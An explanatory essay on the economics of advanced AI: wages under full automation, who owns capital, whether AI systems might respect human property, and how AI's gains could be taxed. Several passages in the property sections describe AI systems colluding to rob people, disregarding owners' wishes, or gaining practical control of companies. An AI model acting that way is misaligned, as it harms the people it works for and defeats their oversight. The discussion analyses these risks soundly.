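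Suppose that the owners of this fixed resource receive a share b of all income, and that machines replace workers one for one. If the total number of workers, human and machine, grows 100-fold, wages change by a factor of 100^(−b):

| Income share of the fixed resource (b) | Change in wages | Rise in productivity needed to restore them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −21% | 26% |
| 15% | −50% | 100% |
| 30% | −75% | 298% |

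The middle row uses the share of income that Allen assigns to land in Britain during the Industrial Revolution. Land probably matters less in rich economies today, though it could become more important if data centres and solar panels covered much of it.

These changes exclude any gains in productivity, which would probably be large in a world with 99 machine workers for every human. If productivity quadrupled, wages would recover in all three rows, but people's bargaining power would not, because they would make up 1% of the workforce and a strike by all of them would reduce output by about 1%.

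### Could wages fall below the cost of living?

Barnett thinks competition from AI could push wages below what a person needs to live, if running an AI system costs less than feeding a person. Before the Industrial Revolution, populations grew faster than farmers could increase the harvest, and most people stayed close to starvation. But wages could not remain below what a person needs to survive, because workers would die and employers would have to compete for the rest. AI systems would remove this limit because they need electricity instead of food.

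Barnett guesses there is a one-in-three chance of this happening within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. He is writing only about wages, and thinks people could still live well on other income.

Barnett's long-run argument is that technology cannot improve forever. If productivity grew by only 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slowed, adding more AI systems would mainly make land and energy scarcer, and wages would fall. The argument is hard to dispute, but Barnett also thinks we are still far from these limits, so it is not much of a guide to the next 20 years.

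The argument for the shorter forecast is different: AI systems may multiply much faster than the equipment they work with. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking. Barnett calls this version "imprecise and potentially misleading", because AI could also speed up construction and research. He also thinks wages may keep rising for many years after companies start using such systems widely. His one-in-three estimate is therefore a judgement rather than a result of his equations.

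More capital has usually raised wages because it needed workers. An AI system that can do a whole job without help competes with workers instead. A common objection is that Barnett counts AI as labour when it is really capital and should therefore raise wages, but the label makes little difference to this competition.

### Why comparative advantage may not help

Many economists reply that people could always find something worth doing, even if machines were better at everything. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which Ricardo made famous. Suppose that in an hour a machine can draft ten contracts or translate ten pages, while a person can draft one contract or translate five pages. The machine is better at both, but it gives up one contract for every page it translates, while the person gives up only a fifth of a contract. Together they produce the most if the person translates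 and the machine drafts as many contracts as people need.

Comparative advantage means that a person can still do something useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the work would pay enough to live on. Suppose a machine translates ten pages an hour and a person translates five. If an hour of machine time costs $1, each page costs 10 cents, and nobody will pay the person more than 50 cents an hour. If machine time is scarce and costs $500 an hour, she can earn up to $250. Her comparative advantage is the same in both cases, but her pay depends on the price of machine time.

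*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) builds an economic model around this idea. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale and sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. His model assumes that AI can do every kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Pay for each kind of work then cannot exceed the value of the computing power needed to do it.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it could do without. Producing energy and defending the country are probably bottlenecks, while the arts and hospitality are probably supplementary. AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Some supplementary work may still be done entirely by people, but only because their labor costs less than the computing power needed to replace it.

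In the model, the total paid to workers is at least as high as before AI. Restrepo explains this by imagining that a cross-section of workers moves to a zone without AI and lives as people did before. They could produce as much there as they used to, so if the rest of the economy uses them efficiently, it must get at least that much value from their work. Individual workers could still lose a great deal, even though the total does not fall.

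The argument works only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Otherwise, as Restrepo acknowledges, the people in the zone would have to compete with AI companies for land and energy. He thinks AI would help increase the supply of both, while Barnett thinks land and energy will eventually run short. This disagreement is the main reason the two economists reach such different conclusions about wages. The zone would also need a government willing to protect it, which neither of them discusses.

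They agree that workers' share of income would become tiny. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can do about 10^21 calculations a second and could one day do 10^54. The estimates for a human brain range from 10^16 to 10^18, so 8 billion brains would do at most about 10^28. These estimates are extremely rough, but even a large error would leave human work with a negligible share of the total.

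### Work that people want other people to do

Imas thinks much human work could keep its value because customers care who does it. A patient may be happy for software to fill in the insurance forms and choose the drug, but still pay extra for a doctor to explain the diagnosis and offer support. Imas calls such jobs the relational sector. If machines made everything else very cheap, people could spend most of their money there.

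Imas and his colleagues asked people how much they would pay, in real money, for an art print. When only one copy existed, people offered much more if they believed a person had made it than if they believed AI had. When there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human-made print but the same for the AI-made one. Imas thinks buyers had valued a connection with the artist, and that making 500 copies destroyed it. He suggests that this is how people differ from horses, since a passenger in a carriage cares about arriving and not about what pulls it. However, one experiment with art prints is not much evidence about a whole economy, and Imas says economists lack the data to tell in how many jobs customers care whether a person does the work.

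Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, also expects people to care about who made something. *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (Cowen, 2026) gives the example of Taylor Swift, who sings about love as a woman who has been in love. Cowen has acted on his prediction by writing less and making about two and a half times as many public appearances as before.

Trammell replies that machines will also produce things nobody has thought of yet. He imagines a Mongolian several centuries ago trying to predict the effects of automation. This person might expect everyone to have all the yoghurt, tents and transport they wanted, and to spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found thousands of new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending.

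The history of computing offers some support for both views. The number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillion-fold, yet the share of income that people spend on computing has fallen, because each extra transistor was worth less than the one before. That suggests people could also tire of what AI produces. But Patel points out that Nvidia's older H100 AI chip costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, even though better chips are available. New uses for AI are evidently keeping demand ahead of supply, at least for now.

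Restrepo suspects that AI could imitate the human touch. He asks whether people would still insist on a human therapist if they could have an AI system that knew them perfectly, never got tired and matched the best therapists in the world. Some people surely would, but he may be right that most would not, especially for medical care.

Even if Imas is right about jobs, relational work might not give people much influence. Patel notes that demand for human baristas comes only from people, not from the machines that build factories and do research. A strike by baristas and singers would annoy their customers but would not stop the power stations or the army. Relational work could therefore preserve people's incomes but not the leverage that miners and railway workers once had.

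### How quickly machines could replace people

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They call AI "normal", though not unimportant, because they think a new AI method changes the economy only after companies have turned it into products, people have learned to use them, and organisations have reorganised their work. Hospitals and other organisations where mistakes are dangerous adopt AI especially slowly. They also expect more and more jobs to involve supervising AI, so that people remain in charge of it.

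Cowen agrees that people will be the slowest part of the process. The United States took about 40 years to distribute electricity well. He thinks AI will take less time to spread, but much longer than the year or two that some people at Anthropic have suggested to him. He expects more leisure eventually, but not mass unemployment, and says AI has so far made him work harder.

This is a reasonable argument against sudden mass unemployment. It is a weaker argument about where the economy will end up, because telephone operators also had about twenty years and most of their jobs still disappeared. AI may also spread faster than electricity did. A factory had to replace its machinery and often its building to make good use of electric motors, but an office can start using new software in a day. And if companies that check their AI systems' work keep losing customers to companies that don't, as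 Kulveit and colleagues fear, supervising AI may not be a secure job.

In Restrepo's model, the speed also depends on what holds automation back. If computing power is scarce, companies automate one task at a time, and workers can gradually move to others. If computing power is plentiful and companies are waiting for better software, each breakthrough can eliminate a kind of work almost at once. People whose jobs machines cannot yet do might earn very high wages for a while, then suddenly lose them.

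Slow adoption would help people stay in control while it lasted. A government that still needed its workers would have more reason to listen to them about taxes, ownership and limits on AI.

### Jobs and pay in 2026

American employment is close to a record high, as Imas says, which makes it hard to argue that AI has already replaced large numbers of workers. But pessimists can cite the official American labour share, which has fallen to a record low.

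Weaker unions and the movement of factories abroad are two possible reasons for the decline in the labour share. Older kinds of automation may also have contributed, which would fit the evidence from Autor and colleagues that automation has eliminated more jobs since 1980. AI may have added to the decline recently, but it cannot be the main cause, because the decline began decades before companies could buy useful AI systems. Much of the apparent decline may even result from changes in how statisticians measure the labour share. Imas cites research finding that it has not fallen at all when measured with consistent methods.

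High employment is not conclusive evidence either. The figure Imas uses covers people aged 25 to 54, so it would miss most of the damage if companies stopped hiring new graduates. It also counts former programmers as employed if they now work in a shop for half the pay. Imas thinks a slow shift into worse jobs could be one of the worst outcomes politically. Governments responded quickly when the COVID-19 pandemic put people out of work, but a gradual decline might never look like an emergency.

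A better test of full automation would be whether any product can be made without human work at any stage. Trammell says none can yet. Even for American computers and electronics, workers across the whole supply chain still receive about half of the income, a share that has been very stable. If that share began to fall towards zero in an important industry, economists would have their first direct evidence that the industry no longer needed human work.

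### Which lessons still apply

Some lessons from earlier machines would hold even if nobody needed human work. New technology usually takes years or decades to spread. People who lose their jobs to it often end up with worse ones, and average wages can lag behind output for longer than a working life. All of this could happen again even if AI is no more disruptive than steam power, so governments have good reason to prepare for it whatever they think about full automation.

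The more encouraging lessons from past technological progress depend on people being needed. British wages caught up with output after 1840 because the new mills and railways could not run without workers. Americans moved into new occupations after 1940 because machines could not do those jobs. Being needed also gave workers bargaining power when they demanded better conditions and the vote. If machines could do every task, we could not assume that wages would keep up with output just because they eventually did before.

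Wages might still rise, because productivity could grow faster than land and energy become scarce. In Restrepo's model, one of the more hopeful ones, workers as a group earn at least as much as they do today. But he also notes that if half of all people stopped working now, the economy would collapse, whereas in his model of the future their absence would make little difference to it. Even well-paid workers would then gain little by striking, and would have to rely on their votes and whatever they owned.

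## Whether owning capital would keep people secure and influential

People who could no longer earn much from work might still own property. Matthew Barnett made this argument when a reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* asked what people could offer AI systems that did almost everything better. He answered that people could trade their land, businesses and investments, and live as retirees do now, on savings and government support. He also argued that the law would protect them as it does today, when neighbours could band together and take someone's house but few people fear this.

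The economist Robin Hanson made a similar argument in 2009, in the Overcoming Bias post *Prefer Law to Values*. He compared deciding what kind of robots to build with choosing a country to retire in. A retiree needs low prices and neighbours who obey the law and leave his savings alone, but he doesn't need them to share his values or want his skills. Hanson thought people's "retirement income" would buy them a "comfortable if not central place" in a world of far more capable robots.

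Neither of them promises people influence. Barnett argues that a peaceful decline in humanity's relative power could even be good. He points out that the aristocracy lost much of its power in the Industrial Revolution, but individual aristocrats were not necessarily worse off, and most other people gained.

The comparison with retirees is incomplete even as an argument about comfort. Most retirees saved from their wages, but a child born after full automation would never have a career to save from. She would depend on an inheritance, a gift or the government.

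### Who owns what today

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

Shares in companies are even more concentrated than other wealth. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned none, although that proportion had been falling. Trammell and Patel give this breakdown of the public company shares that American households held in 2023:

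| Households, by wealth | Part of all shares | Average holding, compared with the national average |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | 54 times as much |
| Next 9% | 39% | 4.3 times as much |
| Next 40% | 6% | About a seventh |
| Poorest 50% | 1% | A fiftieth |

These figures imply a Gini coefficient of about 0.9 even if everyone within each group owned the same amount, and the true figure is probably well above that.

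The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, usually their own homes. Trammell and Patel think a cheap house is one of the worst things to own during a leap in automation, because nobody needs it to make robots or computers and the very rich will not want to live in it. Its value comes mostly from the building and from being near other people, and little comes from the land. The $411,000 price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

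A family with $25,000 of equity in a small house in Kansas City might see very little of the growth that Scott Alexander calculates is possible for $25,000 in the stock market. This makes his calculation less reassuring.

People in poor countries would start even further behind. For about 75 years the poorest countries have, on average, grown faster than the richest, because they had plenty of workers who became much more productive with modern equipment. If machines did the work, that advantage would disappear, and countries' incomes would be roughly proportional to the capital they started with. Oil or minerals would help some countries, but natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, and foreigners own many of the resources in developing countries (about half in South Africa).

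### Why the gap could keep widening

Suppose two sisters each inherit $100,000 and earn 10% a year on it. One reinvests everything, while the other spends half of her returns. After 30 years the first has about $1.7 million and the second about $430,000. Today the second sister could make up some of the difference with a good salary, and as savers build up capital, returns tend to fall and wages tend to rise, which narrows the gap. Trammell and Patel expect this correction to stop once capital can replace labour, and inequality to keep growing unless governments redistribute.

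Rich people already tend to save a larger part of their income. They also tend to earn higher returns, partly because some investments have fixed costs. Hiring an expert to examine a start-up might cost $100,000, which an investor putting in $100 million can easily afford but one putting in $5,000 cannot. Trammell and Patel cite Thomas Piketty's finding that between 1980 and 2010 the American universities with the largest endowments earned the highest returns.

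New companies often grow fastest before they sell shares to the public, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. Private companies accounted for 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and now account for 19%, according to Trammell and Patel. They think this is mainly because more of a company's value now lies in technology that outsiders find hard to judge. A large investor can pay to examine the technology in private, but a company that explained it to the public would also reveal it to competitors.

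If everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. (The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.) If saving rates and returns differed between people, the coefficient could keep rising towards 1. In the past, heirs have often squandered family fortunes. Trammell and Patel expect more of the rich to prevent this by leaving their money in trusts that their descendants cannot spend quickly.

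### Getting richer while losing influence

A reader challenged Barnett on this point, asking whether AI systems would eventually own everything if they earned higher returns than people did. To see what would happen, suppose most people together own 90% of all wealth and earn 20% a year. The other 10% belongs to a few rich investors, or to AI systems that own property, and earns 30%. Both groups reinvest all their returns.

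| Time passed | The majority's wealth, compared with the start | The majority's share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 6 times | 80% |
| 20 years | 38 times | 64% |
| 30 years | 237 times | 45% |
| 40 years | 1,470 times | 27% |
| 50 years | 9,100 times | 14% |

After 50 years, a family that started with $10,000 has $91 million. But the other group now has six times as much money as the majority, even though nobody stole from the majority or broke a law. That group can outvote the majority in companies and outspend it in politics, and most businesses will care more about what that group wants.

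The example favors the majority in two ways. It assumes that they start with 90% of the wealth, although the poorer half of Americans own almost no shares. It also assumes that they never spend their returns, although retirees live on theirs. If the majority spent a quarter of their returns each year and the other group spent nothing, the majority would hold only about 2% of the wealth after 50 years.

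Whether they stayed comfortable would depend partly on what they wanted to buy. Machines could make more cars and medicines, but not much more coastline. If the price of a house by the sea rose in line with total wealth, the majority in the first version of the example could afford less than a sixth as many such houses as at the start. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that modest savings and secure property rights could support a person's descendants for a long time, but that richer people might outbid them for sea views. This would be less of a problem if the richer people preferred mountains, so people might be better off among AI systems whose wants were very different from their own.

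The gap in returns matters much less if growth is slow. At the low returns Albrecht expects in the long run, with the majority earning 3% a year and the other group 5%, the majority would still hold 77% of all wealth after 50 years but would be only about four times as rich as at the start. So the very high returns that would make small savers rich are also the most likely to leave them with a tiny share of all wealth.

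### Buying shares in AI companies

In their late 2025 essay, Trammell and Patel complained that the sultan of Oman could invest in xAI but Americans could not hold it directly in their retirement accounts. This has become less true since SpaceX, which now includes xAI, sold shares to the public in June 2026 and Anthropic followed in November. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a first public sale of shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It set aside up to 20% of the shares for small investors, as Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*.

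Many people with a pension or an index fund already owned a little of Anthropic without knowing it, through shares in Amazon and Google's parent company. Amazon and Google each had a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Microsoft similarly owns part of OpenAI.

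However, the public could not buy Anthropic shares directly until most of the company's growth so far had happened. Seven people founded it in 2021, and at the offer price of $83 a share it was worth about $1.1 trillion. Small investors who did not receive shares at that price had to pay more. Trading opened at $111.50 and the price fell to around $95 by mid-afternoon, so anyone who bought at the start was down about 15%.

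Trammell and Patel suspect that companies will have less reason to sell shares to the public as wealth becomes more concentrated. If a few people owned nearly everything, few companies would pay to list their shares just "to get access to everyone else's nickels". For now, AI companies need too much money to turn away small investors. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal.

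Buying shares in Anthropic gives the public little say in the company. Only one of its five classes of common stock is for sale, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Holders of that class together have 49.9% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The seven co-founders have the other 50.1% through a single special share. They decide by majority how to use it, so any four of them can outvote all the other shareholders combined, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. A separate trust chooses most of the board.

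KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* says Anthropic designed this structure to protect itself from investor pressure, so that it can pursue what it considers best for humanity. There may be good reasons for that, since shareholders who want quick profits could push a company to risk everyone's safety. But if other AI companies do the same, people could own much of the industry and have no way to change what it does except by selling their shares.

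Even if every share carried an equal vote, the richest tenth of American households would still outvote everyone else whenever they agreed, because they own 93% of the shares that households hold.

### How landowners lost ground to industrialists

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, draws a less optimistic lesson than Barnett does from the decline of the aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small class of landowners held most of the capital and controlled politics. Canals, railways and factories needed enormous investments, so these landowners were well placed to own the new economy too, but within 100 to 200 years they were minor figures at best. This account fits Nicholas Crafts's finding that British profits grew at the expense of landowners' rents.

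Millidge thinks the landowners failed partly because the main form of capital changed. They knew what a field would yield but not how to judge a steel mill. AI could similarly move most of the economy's value into assets that hardly exist today, and people who own a lot of today's capital might be slow to switch.

An index fund lets an investor who cannot pick the winners own a small piece of many companies, but only those already on the stock market. In a period of rapid change, much of the growth goes to new companies, some of which never need much outside money. Many early industrialists borrowed enough for one factory or mine, then used its profits to pay for the next.

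Investors may also charge too little for their capital. A landlord could take nearly everything a tenant farmer produced beyond the bare cost of living, because he knew how much the land would yield. He could not do this to a factory owner, because he did not know how much the site was worth to the factory. Similarly, people who fund AI businesses they do not understand will probably leave a good part of the gains to whoever runs them. Even small losses add up. If the original owners' share of the economy shrank by 1% in each round of investment, they would hold about 37% after 100 rounds. If it halved each time, they would have less than 1% after seven.

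Whether this would disempower people in general depends on who receives what the old owners lose. In the Industrial Revolution, it went to other people, many of whom had started with little. Millidge expects it to go to AI systems this time, but that would require them to be able to hold property, formally or in practice. Otherwise, the gains would go to the founders and investors behind the AI businesses, and a few people would end up in control. Millidge sees little commercial reason to build AI systems that act for themselves instead of following instructions. He fears that such systems could still appear through mistakes, malice or a slow increase in the freedom companies give them, and he wants laws that ensure people can inspect and control AI systems.

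His last point applies even if people still legally own everything. Shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do, and someone who owns a thousandth of a percent of 500 companies has little reason to study any of them. AI systems running the companies would work faster than the owners and might understand the business far better. Millidge thinks people could therefore lose practical control long before they lost ownership. That would depend partly on whether the AI managers kept following the owners' wishes.

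Like Barnett, Millidge thinks people might live very well through this change. He expects those who start with substantial capital and invest it carefully to become much richer, and he thinks governments may support people who have no role in the economy. He also expects the change to take decades or even centuries, which would give people more time to respond than a sudden takeover would.

### Whether AI advisers could help small investors

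Ordinary people would not have to understand the new economy if AI systems could invest for them. Trammell and Patel expect investing talent to stop mattering, because people with the same budget for advice would get equally good advice. AI could also judge technology that outsiders now find hard to value, and pool millions of small savings accounts into funds big enough to invest where the rich do. This is a good reply to part of Millidge's argument, because a landowner in 1800 had no adviser who understood steel mills.

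Investment advice from AI would narrow the gap in returns between rich and poor but not close it. A billionaire could still spend more on advice than a teacher could, and good advice does not help people invest in a private company that refuses their money. Trammell and Patel doubt that the gap will ever disappear, and they think it very unlikely that the poor would earn higher returns than the rich. Governments could help by making it easier for companies to list on the stock market, or by letting banks take more risk when they invest ordinary deposits. Even with equal returns, people who lived on their investments would fall behind owners who reinvested everything.

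An adviser cannot give its clients control over the companies it invests in for them. At best, a fund that held shares for millions of people could vote the way those people wanted, if the shares carried votes.

### Why AI systems might respect human property

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusions follow from their assumptions, but thinks the assumptions make little sense. Like most economists who replied to their essay, Trammell and Patel assume that people remain in control, still own most of the capital, and can rely on the law to protect it indefinitely. Mowshowitz asks why any of this should be true if AI systems outperform people at everything. If the law let AI systems own property, he expects they would end up with nearly all of it, because the best investors would be AI systems told to earn as much as possible.

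He does not much mind inequality in itself. If he had 1,000 times what he has now, and neither he nor his family aged, he would gladly let other people own galaxies, as long as politics stayed stable. He objects that the economists are arguing over how to divide wealth that people might not be able to keep.

This is a fair criticism of the economic debate, but it does not show that people would lose their property. Several writers have tried to explain why powerful AI systems might leave that property alone. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that under present law people and AI systems would each do best by disabling or destroying the other, but that both could gain more from a long series of small trades if AI systems could own property and make contracts. AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) points out that their proposal assumes AI systems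 would want to hire people, for example to maintain data centres. Under full automation, AI systems would have little reason to hire anyone.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that people's property could be safe even if they did nothing useful. He compares their position to that of Alaskans, whose state holds about $1 trillion in wealth by his estimate, excluding federal property. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they could easily win a war. Some Americans would object out of sympathy, but Assadi thinks the states hold back mainly because nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards, and people would stop investing. AI systems that owned property would have the same reason not to rob people.

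*Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes how a shared legal system could protect the weak. If 100 equally powerful AI systems shared a legal system with people, robbing the people would take an alliance of more than 50 systems. A system that tried to organise one would have to approach dozens of others, any of which might report the plot, and each would have to wonder whether the alliance would turn on it next.

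This protection may not hold if one AI system is stronger than all the others together, since it would have nothing to fear from them. It may also fail if AI systems coordinate well enough to agree to rob people but not each other. An obvious dividing line makes such an agreement easier, because under a rule like "take from humans only", each system could be fairly confident that it would not be next. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* therefore recommends that people and AI systems live under the same laws and work in mixed groups, so that the line stays blurred.

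A society can rob one group and still protect everyone else's property. In the 1830s, the United States forced the Cherokees off their land despite its treaties with them. Assadi thinks this was a damaging mistake, because it gave other tribes less reason to trust American promises. But that didn't stop the government, and white Americans went on trusting that their own property was safe.

Assadi considers the British colonisation of Tasmania the clearest case in which colonists gained by taking everything. They were vastly more powerful than the Aboriginal Tasmanians, shared no legal system with them and found no authority to negotiate with. He concludes that people would be in most danger if a separate and far stronger society of AI systems appeared suddenly. He thinks AI will more likely join the human economy gradually. In early 2026 he put the chance of a sudden leap driven by AI improving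 its own software at 5% to 10%. If he is wrong and such a society does appear suddenly, precedent would offer people little protection.

Even if Assadi's plan worked, it would protect people's comfort better than their influence. AI systems would have a reason to respect property because they would own some. But if they invested better than people, their share of it would keep growing, as in the example of the two groups.

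### Why governments might seize it

If AI systems owned nothing and simply obeyed, they would threaten human owners less but would have no stake in protecting those owners. The blogger Borretti writes in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* that governments would then be the danger, even to billionaires.

In the past, governments that seized property on a large scale usually did serious damage to their own economies, because people who expect the state to take what they produce have little reason to produce it. After the Russian Revolution, the Bolsheviks took over industry and confiscated peasants' crops. The economy collapsed, and Lenin gave up the policy within a few years.

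Borretti argues that this restraint would disappear once AI systems did all the work. If a government at war took over a missile company, the same machines would keep making the same missiles the next day, with generals on the board instead of shareholders. The former owners would have no army and could offer no work that anyone needed. The poor, who already resent billionaires, would be unlikely to defend them.

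This is a serious objection to relying on shares, though Borretti probably underrates what owners could do. Rich people can fund election campaigns and buy newspapers. They can also invest abroad, which Trammell and Patel expect to become easier under full automation, so if a government seized factories, investors might stop building new ones in that country. Losing that investment would matter less to the government if the seized machines could build more machines. People with a few thousand dollars in a pension fund cannot buy newspapers, so they would depend on the courts or their votes.

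Owners would also have much less room for error. Today someone who loses her savings to a fraud or a bad investment can usually go back to work, and her children can earn a living even if she leaves them nothing. After full automation, a family that lost its capital might never be able to rebuild it. Like people who had never owned any, the family would have to live on charity or on what the government chose to pay. Because of this risk, Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to limit how quickly people can spend what they own.

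## How AI's gains could be taxed and shared

People without capital would need someone to give them income or assets. As Philip Trammell told Patel, a government has to decide separately how to raise the money and how to hand it out. It could, for example, tax household spending and use the revenue to buy shares for every citizen.

### What people would receive

| Scheme | Where the money comes from | Who decides | What people gain |
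|---|---|---|---|
| Cash income for all | Any tax | The legislature | Income |
| Progressive tax on capital or inheritances | Owners of large fortunes | The legislature, ideally together with other countries | Income, or capital if the government passes it on |
| Consumption tax | People who spend | The legislature | Income, or shares bought with the revenue |
| Token tax | Sales of AI services | The legislature of the country where customers use the AI | Income or public services |
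| Public wealth fund | Shares that the state holds | Politicians and fund managers | Income or services, and a say through the state |
| Shares or computing power for each citizen | Assets that the state buys or takes | Each citizen, within any limits on selling | Income and ownership, plus votes if the shares carry them |
| Company pledges | The company's profits or shares | The company | Whatever the company offers |

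In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank schemes for sharing AI's gains by how much control they give citizens over the machines that produce the income. Under a basic income, citizens can influence companies only by electing politicians who tax and regulate them. A public fund can also vote as a shareholder, and it keeps receiving dividends if a company moves abroad. Citizens who own shares themselves do not need the state to vote or collect dividends for them.

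The ranking is approximate. A fund that answers to voters and uses its shareholder votes forcefully might have more influence over companies than 200 million small shareholders acting separately. Sam Altman has suggested giving everyone computing power, which people could use or sell, but it would not give them a vote in any company.

Trammell and Ho also consider giving each citizen legal ownership of particular machines, along with a switch to shut them down. People could then stop production together, as workers do in a strike. They admit that this might sound "cartoonish" and that switches on critical infrastructure could be very dangerous. Unlike the other schemes, though, this one would give people a way to withhold something the economy needs.

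Alex Imas worries about the politics of a basic income. If people depend on a cheque for their basic needs, he told Patel, "it really matters who's in power". On this point he prefers giving people shares in companies, but the government might choose the wrong companies, and shares handed out today would do little for someone who lost her job six months later. A negative income tax, which tops up low incomes, would protect her from the day it took effect. Imas therefore expects countries to need several schemes at once.

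People could also use a basic income to buy shares. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a state might hand out shares anyway: people may save too little, widespread ownership may protect everyone from a powerful few, and a large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of individuals.

### Why capital is hard to tax

Trammell and Patel want a high tax on capital, with higher rates on larger fortunes. They would tax big inheritances especially heavily and add to small ones, perhaps starting with a payment to every baby. People seem to care less about their heirs' money than about their own, and roughly half of what they leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. An inheritance tax should therefore do less to discourage saving than a tax on the living.

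The main difficulty in taxing AI's gains is that capital can move. Investors can avoid a tax by building their next factory somewhere else without moving themselves, while workers would have to leave their homes and friends.

Suppose an investor has $100 million in each of two countries, and one country raises its tax on capital. He leaves his existing factories where they are but puts all new investment in the other country. If he earns 5% a year, Trammell and Patel calculate that the low-tax country will have twice as much of his capital after around a decade. If he earns 100% a year, this happens within the first year. A government would then have months, rather than years, to notice and correct a mistake.

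Full automation would make moving easier in other ways too. Owners have to replace machines that quickly become obsolete, and they can put the replacements in another country. Factories that need no skilled workers can go almost anywhere, perhaps even to international waters or outer space, where no country could easily tax them.

Trammell and Patel conclude that countries would have to tax capital together. Today they can put pressure on a tax haven because its economy is small and its population limits how far it can grow. An automated haven would not have that limit. If it started with 1% of the world economy and doubled every year while the rest grew by 20%, after nine years it would be as large as all other countries combined and might be too powerful to punish. Trammell and Patel have a "tenuous hope" that AI could help countries monitor one another and make credible threats against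 those that cheat.

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinational companies should pay a tax rate of at least 15%, and many have since passed laws to enforce this. But in June 2025 the G7 group of rich countries agreed to exempt American-owned companies, which include most of the leading AI developers, from the main rules.

These problems apply mainly to the extreme case. AI companies still need scarce chips, reliable electricity and customers in rich countries, so for now a government that controls access to any of these has some power to tax them.

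### What a capital tax would cost

Albrecht thinks a tax on capital would hurt workers even if every country adopted it, because owners who couldn't avoid the tax by moving their capital abroad could still save less. Suppose savers insist on earning 4% a year after tax. If governments take 20% of their returns, an investment has to earn 5% before tax to be worth making. Savers will spend their money rather than fund machines that earn less than that, and workers with fewer machines produce less and earn lower wages.

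This is a strong objection while people still earn wages, which could be for decades. It is weaker under full automation, when there would be little left of wages to protect. The tax would still slow growth, though, and a made-up economy shows by how much. All income comes from capital, which earns 30% a year. Owners reinvest everything they have left after tax, and the people who receive the revenue spend it all. After 20 years, the results are as follows:

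| Tax on capital income | Size of the economy, compared with the start | Yearly payments, compared with all income at the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 190 times | None |
| 1% | 181 times | 1.8 times |
| 20% | 74 times | 15 times |
| 50% | 16 times | 8 times |

A 1% tax slows growth only slightly and still pays recipients more than the whole economy earned at the start. This supports Scott Alexander's view that a very small share could keep people comfortable. A 20% tax pays them about eight times as much after 20 years, but after about 67 years they would have received more under the 1% tax. A 50% tax slows growth so much that by year 20 recipients are worse off than they would be under the 20% tax.

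The growth is lost because the recipients spend the money. If the government bought shares for them instead, and they reinvested the dividends, the economy in this example would grow as fast as it does without a tax. But people with no wages cannot wait 20 years for their first dividend.

Albrecht also disputes that a capital tax is the only option, citing the economist Basil Halperin, who points out that governments could tax consumption or land. In a note they added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, would not discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later. But a billionaire who reinvests everything pays nothing until he spends, and he keeps the power that comes with owning companies. Trammell and Patel expect ownership to keep concentrating under such a tax.

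A land tax cannot reduce the amount of land or drive it abroad. But the government cannot collect more than landowners earn, and natural resources earn only about 5% of all income, which Trammell and Patel consider too little to contain inequality. Still, 5% is five times the 1% in Alexander's calculation, so a land tax could do a lot to keep people comfortable in a much larger economy, even if it did little to spread control.

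Trammell and Patel also suggest requiring rich people to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American law requires of foundations. This would in effect be a 100% tax on saving above a certain level, and it would stop the fortunes of the most patient savers from outgrowing all the others.

### Taxing the use of AI

A government could also tax AI where people use it. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. AI companies already bill many customers by the token. With a 10% tax, a company that charged $1 would owe the government 10 cents.

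The company could report too few tokens, so the cloud provider that runs the model would check. It would first estimate the number of tokens from outside the model. If that failed, it would charge a standard amount based on average use. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the system. Rates would have to vary by language, because the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another.

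The main attraction of the token tax is that it is owed where the customers are, so an AI company that moves its headquarters or data centres still owes tax on what it sells in Brazil or Kenya. Irwin and colleagues rate the tax as easy to audit and less likely to harm innovation than a higher corporation tax, but these ratings are their judgements, not measurements.

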